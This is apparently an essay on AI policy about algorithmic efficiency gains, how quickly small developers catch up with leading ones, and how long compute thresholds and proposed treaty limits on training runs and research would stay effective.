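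Small developers have clearly fallen behind at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of leading models' performance to training compute. Compute rose nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, to GPT-4.5, the best of their last, while the efficiency gain shared by all developers was 7.5-fold. The compute figures for GPT-4.5 and other proprietary models are outside estimates, but even if they were off by a factor of ten, compute would still have grown far more than efficiency.

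### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe the spread of capabilities with a simple model:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into FLOP, and f_a converts FLOP into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. Either change has an access effect (a given level of performance costs less) and a performance effect (a given investment achieves more). The terms "access effect" and "performance effect" come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to methods that need less data.

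As training becomes more efficient, a new capability comes within reach of developers with large budgets first, then those with moderate budgets, and finally individuals with very small budgets. By then the large developers have moved on to better models. Pilz and colleagues want governments and leading developers to use the delay to find dangerous capabilities and prepare defences before others can reproduce them.

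If budgets stay constant and everyone has the same methods, the delay is easy to calculate:

delay in years = log(ratio of budgets) / log(yearly fall in cost)

With chips improving 49% a year, a developer with a thousandth of a rival's budget would need about 4.6 years to match what the rival can train today if algorithms improve threefold a year. It would need 8.1 years if they improve 1.57-fold a year and 2.6 years if they improve 10-fold.

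A single figure for the delay is misleading when innovations depend on scale, because these innovations cut costs most for capabilities that a small developer may still be unable to afford. A small developer training near the point where the old and new methods' curves cross gains almost nothing from switching to the new method, while a large developer may gain a capability nobody had before.

Several other factors change the order or the size of the lead. Leading developers have raised their budgets much faster than others, which prolongs the delay. A ceiling on useful performance shortens it. For example, programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task improves performance very little. In direct competition, such as financial trading, even a small lead can be worth a lot.

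### Secrecy and borrowed compute

A small developer cannot benefit from an algorithm it does not know about. OpenAI published the design, data and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of these for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues argue that innovations at leading companies now spread mainly when employees change jobs, someone leaks them or others rediscover them. Scale-dependent innovations may be especially easy to keep secret, because outsiders cannot afford the runs that would show their full value. The large differences in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between developers suggest that unshared methods already matter, although better data could explain some of the differences.

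Small developers can, however, benefit from the compute used to train larger models. By distilling a larger model, or downloading one and continuing its training, a small developer can reach a capability that it could never afford to train from scratch. This also complicates legal limits based on training compute. *Thomson* (2026) describes the continued training of existing frontier models and reports about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for its larger model. That is less than a twentieth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Union's stricter duties begin, and the developers conclude that those duties do not apply.

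*Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes much stricter controls on AI, suggests instead that a fine-tuned model's total compute include the original model's training and the preparation of the new data, and that a distilled model's total include its teacher's training. A developer then could not get below a limit by starting from someone else's large model. But the rule would be hard to apply when the training data includes web text that happens to contain AI-written pages, or when a developer has never disclosed the teacher's training compute.

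### Catching up in the long run

Small developers may eventually catch up even if they progress slowly. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a leading developer, whose compute spending grows exponentially, with a "meek" one, whose spending stays constant. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms, and both approach the same irreducible loss. The difference in loss between them first grows and then shrinks towards zero.

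*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) shows that this result depends on how one measures capability. The two developers converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. If the measure has no upper limit, they generally converge only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly.

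The length of task that a model can complete grows much faster than its accuracy on a single step. Suppose a task consists of many steps, all of which must succeed. A model that fails on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one that fails on 0.1% has the same chance with about 690. The second model can do tasks ten times as long, although its success rate on each step is less than one percentage point higher. Whether a small developer has caught up therefore depends on whether users need a model to do short tasks reliably or to complete the longest possible ones.

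Fogelson and colleagues argue that scale-dependent progress would not change which measures converge, because a steeper curve has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending. They may be right about the eventual outcome, but convergence could take much longer.

For example, suppose both developers start with the same model and a scaling exponent of 0.154. The leader's compute grows fivefold a year, while the small developer's grows only 1.49-fold, through cheaper chips. If algorithms improve threefold a year for both, the difference in loss peaks after about 3 years at 21% of the starting reducible loss and falls below 5% after about 13 years. If the small developer's algorithms instead improve only 1.57-fold a year, the difference peaks at 40% and takes about 23 years to fall below 5%. Few governments plan that far ahead, and none of these growth rates is likely to last that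 long.

For some dangers, whether others cross a fixed threshold matters more than how far ahead the leader is. A model that can reliably guide a novice through making a biological weapon is dangerous even if a much better model exists. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that, for such capabilities, controls on compute delay a rival but do not stop it permanently. Where attackers and defenders compete, as in computer security, a lasting lead could still protect people.

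### What slow progress in small runs means for a limit

A limit of 10^24 FLOP fails once someone can train a dangerous model with less compute than that. When this happens depends on how much compute such a model needs, which is the same for a student, a company or a government using the same algorithm and data. Slow progress in what a $26 training run can do is weak evidence that the limit will last, because it doesn't measure how fast the compute needed for a dangerous model is falling.

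Taken at face value, the historical curves instead show larger efficiency gains at larger scales. For a modern run of 10^16 FLOP, they give a 37-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 1.4-fold a year. For a modern run of 10^24 FLOP, they give about 15,000-fold, or 2.4-fold a year. The second figure is unreliable because it extends the LSTM's curve more than ten orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the experiments. But if the transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's, the compute needed for advanced capabilities fell faster than the compute needed for simple ones.

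The argument that a compute limit will last longer is stronger for innovations developers have already adopted. The switch to the transformer cut the compute needed for each capability once and cannot do so again. A forecaster who mistakes the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM for new progress will expect required compute to fall faster and the limit to fail sooner than they actually will.

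This correction does not explain all of the rapid progress. The studies that found required compute falling about 10-fold or 16-fold a year, including *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked at recent models, built long after the switch from LSTMs. Better data, post-training and distillation more likely explain those rates.

A future innovation with a steeper scaling curve would weaken the compute limit much more. An example would be a new architecture that matches the transformer at 10^18 FLOP and has a scaling exponent that exceeds the transformer's by the same ratio as the transformer's exceeds the LSTM's.

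| Compute a capability needs with a transformer (FLOP) | Compute with the new architecture (FLOP) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 5 × 10^18 | 1.9-fold |
| 10^22 | 8 × 10^20 | 13-fold |
| 10^24 | 2 × 10^22 | 48-fold |
| 10^26 | 6 × 10^23 | 170-fold |

A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall below a limit of 10^24 FLOP as soon as developers adopted the new architecture. Researchers who had tested it only at 10^19 FLOP would have seen less than a twofold gain and might not have warned anyone.

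### How long a hundredfold fall takes

If a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the law sets a limit of 10^24, developers who stay under the limit can't reach the capability until the compute needed has fallen a hundredfold. If the compute needed falls by a constant factor r each year, this takes log(100) / log(r) years.

The table uses four rates. The lowest is the 1.57-fold measured in small runs, and the next is the usual threefold. The third is 10-fold, Anson Ho's best guess within a wide range, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The highest is 60-fold, the top of a range that starts at 3-fold in Barnett (2026), *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development.

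| Yearly fall in required compute | Years for a hundredfold fall | Compute needed after five years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 10.2 | 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 4 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 10^21 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.3 × 10^17 |

Some of these rates cannot continue for long. At the 60-fold yearly rate in the last row, a run costing about 30 cents could in five years match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today. That rate comes from two years of test scores, and some of the newer models were probably trained on the outputs of stronger ones. If a limit worked, developers would have no models to copy that were stronger than those trained before it took effect, so catch-up at 60-fold a year would be much less likely for new capabilities.

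#### Why the rate at 10^19 FLOP does not transfer

The 1.57-fold rate is also an unreliable guide to efficiency gains at 10^24 FLOP. It describes how much less compute modern methods need to match the test scores of a 2019-style model trained with 10^19 FLOP. A dangerous capability would be far beyond such a model, and the compute needed to reach it could have fallen at a very different rate.

The experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data* also left out several possible gains, including those from better tokenizers, synthetic data and the reinforcement learning behind much of the recent progress.

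The 2025 recipe in the experiment, OLMo-2, is a dense model, so the measured 15-fold gain doesn't include savings from a mixture-of-experts design. By the formula of Tian and colleagues, such a design cuts the compute needed by about 3.6-fold at 10^19 FLOP and 12-fold at 10^24, although 10^24 is far beyond the scale of their runs. If these savings multiplied with the measured gain, the total over six years would be about 54-fold at 10^19 and 170-fold at 10^24. That is 1.9-fold a year at the smaller scale and 2.4-fold at the larger, so a hundredfold fall in the compute needed would take about 7 years and 5 years respectively.

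But the true rate at 10^24 FLOP could be lower than 1.57-fold, at least for pretraining on web text, because careful data filtering may help large models less. Developers also train leading models on far more text than the compute-optimal amount, so they have less text to spare.

### Limits on training and restrictions on research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also prohibit groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works and whose staff think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

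The treaty would restrict research on better algorithms too. Scher and colleagues call such a restriction "normally a bad idea" but think this one is necessary, for three reasons:

- Steady progress would cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year.
- A single discovery could cut it much faster, as the transformer did.
- Researchers might find a kind of AI that needs far less compute than present methods.

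Steady algorithmic progress threatens the treaty's limit on chips as well as its limit on training runs. At 35% of their peak speed, 16 H100s take about three weeks to perform 10^22 FLOP and nearly six years to perform 10^24. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the treaty would have to cut the permitted number of chips to a third each year to keep the same protection. The allowance would fall below one H100 in two and a half years, or in about six years if algorithms improved 1.57-fold a year.

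Tillman, writing for Forethought in August 2026, argues that scale dependence weakens the case for restricting research. If most improvements bring large gains only when training runs grow, a cap on run size also slows algorithmic progress. Progress under a cap would then be slower than the threefold rate, so the cap would work better than its supporters expect and governments would have less need to restrict research. Tillman calls the evidence only moderate and accepts that future algorithms may behave differently.

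The argument is strongest for innovations that help only above the cap. An innovation whose advantage grows between 10^18 and 10^24 FLOP would remain fully available under a 10^24 cap, and that range includes most of the gains in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. The slow efficiency gains they estimate for small runs would be a good reason for optimism about a cap at 10^18 FLOP, but nobody is proposing a cap that low.

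Scale dependence also makes sudden jumps more worrying. Scher and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, or about two years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a 352-fold gain at 2023 budgets, or about 1,300-fold with compute-optimal training. Another discovery of that kind could erase a hundredfold safety margin at once. Restrictions on research would therefore still be useful, though more for preventing rare breakthroughs than small yearly improvements.

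A cap on training compute would probably not prevent such a discovery. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute past innovations took to develop. Even a cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, or a limit of eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of them. This count ignores how valuable each innovation was, so the excluded half could have brought more or less than half of the gains. But the most valuable one, the transformer, would have been allowed. Its original training run used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, about 3,000 times less than the level at which the proposed treaty would begin monitoring. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* similarly predicts that export controls on chips would slow progress without fully preventing it.

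Tillman's analysis also implies that allowing larger training runs makes it harder to hold back research. This is a problem for plans that try to do both, such as AI 2040, which would let runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. Larger runs make a scale-dependent innovation easier to notice, because even a poor version outperforms the old method by a wide margin. If the transformer had never been invented, an engineer who tried a badly built one at today's training budgets would immediately see that it was better than an LSTM.

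Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He lists continued algorithmic progress among changes that are almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can withdraw a published method. That is a good reason to act before a discovery, but the short timescale depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. In six months, required compute would fall about 8-fold if the annual rate were 60-fold, 1.7-fold if it were threefold, and 1.25-fold if it were 1.57-fold. With a hundredfold margin, only the fastest of these rates would make research restrictions urgent within months, but threefold progress a year would use up a twofold margin in under eight months.

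Nobody knows how large the margin is, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly for that reason, and their treaty would let members change it later. Members could also measure progress at the limit itself by having a monitored laboratory train a model each year with just under 10^24 FLOP, using the best permitted methods, and test it for dangerous capabilities. Each training run would cost about $2.6 million at the price used earlier, and members would not have to extrapolate from smaller runs.
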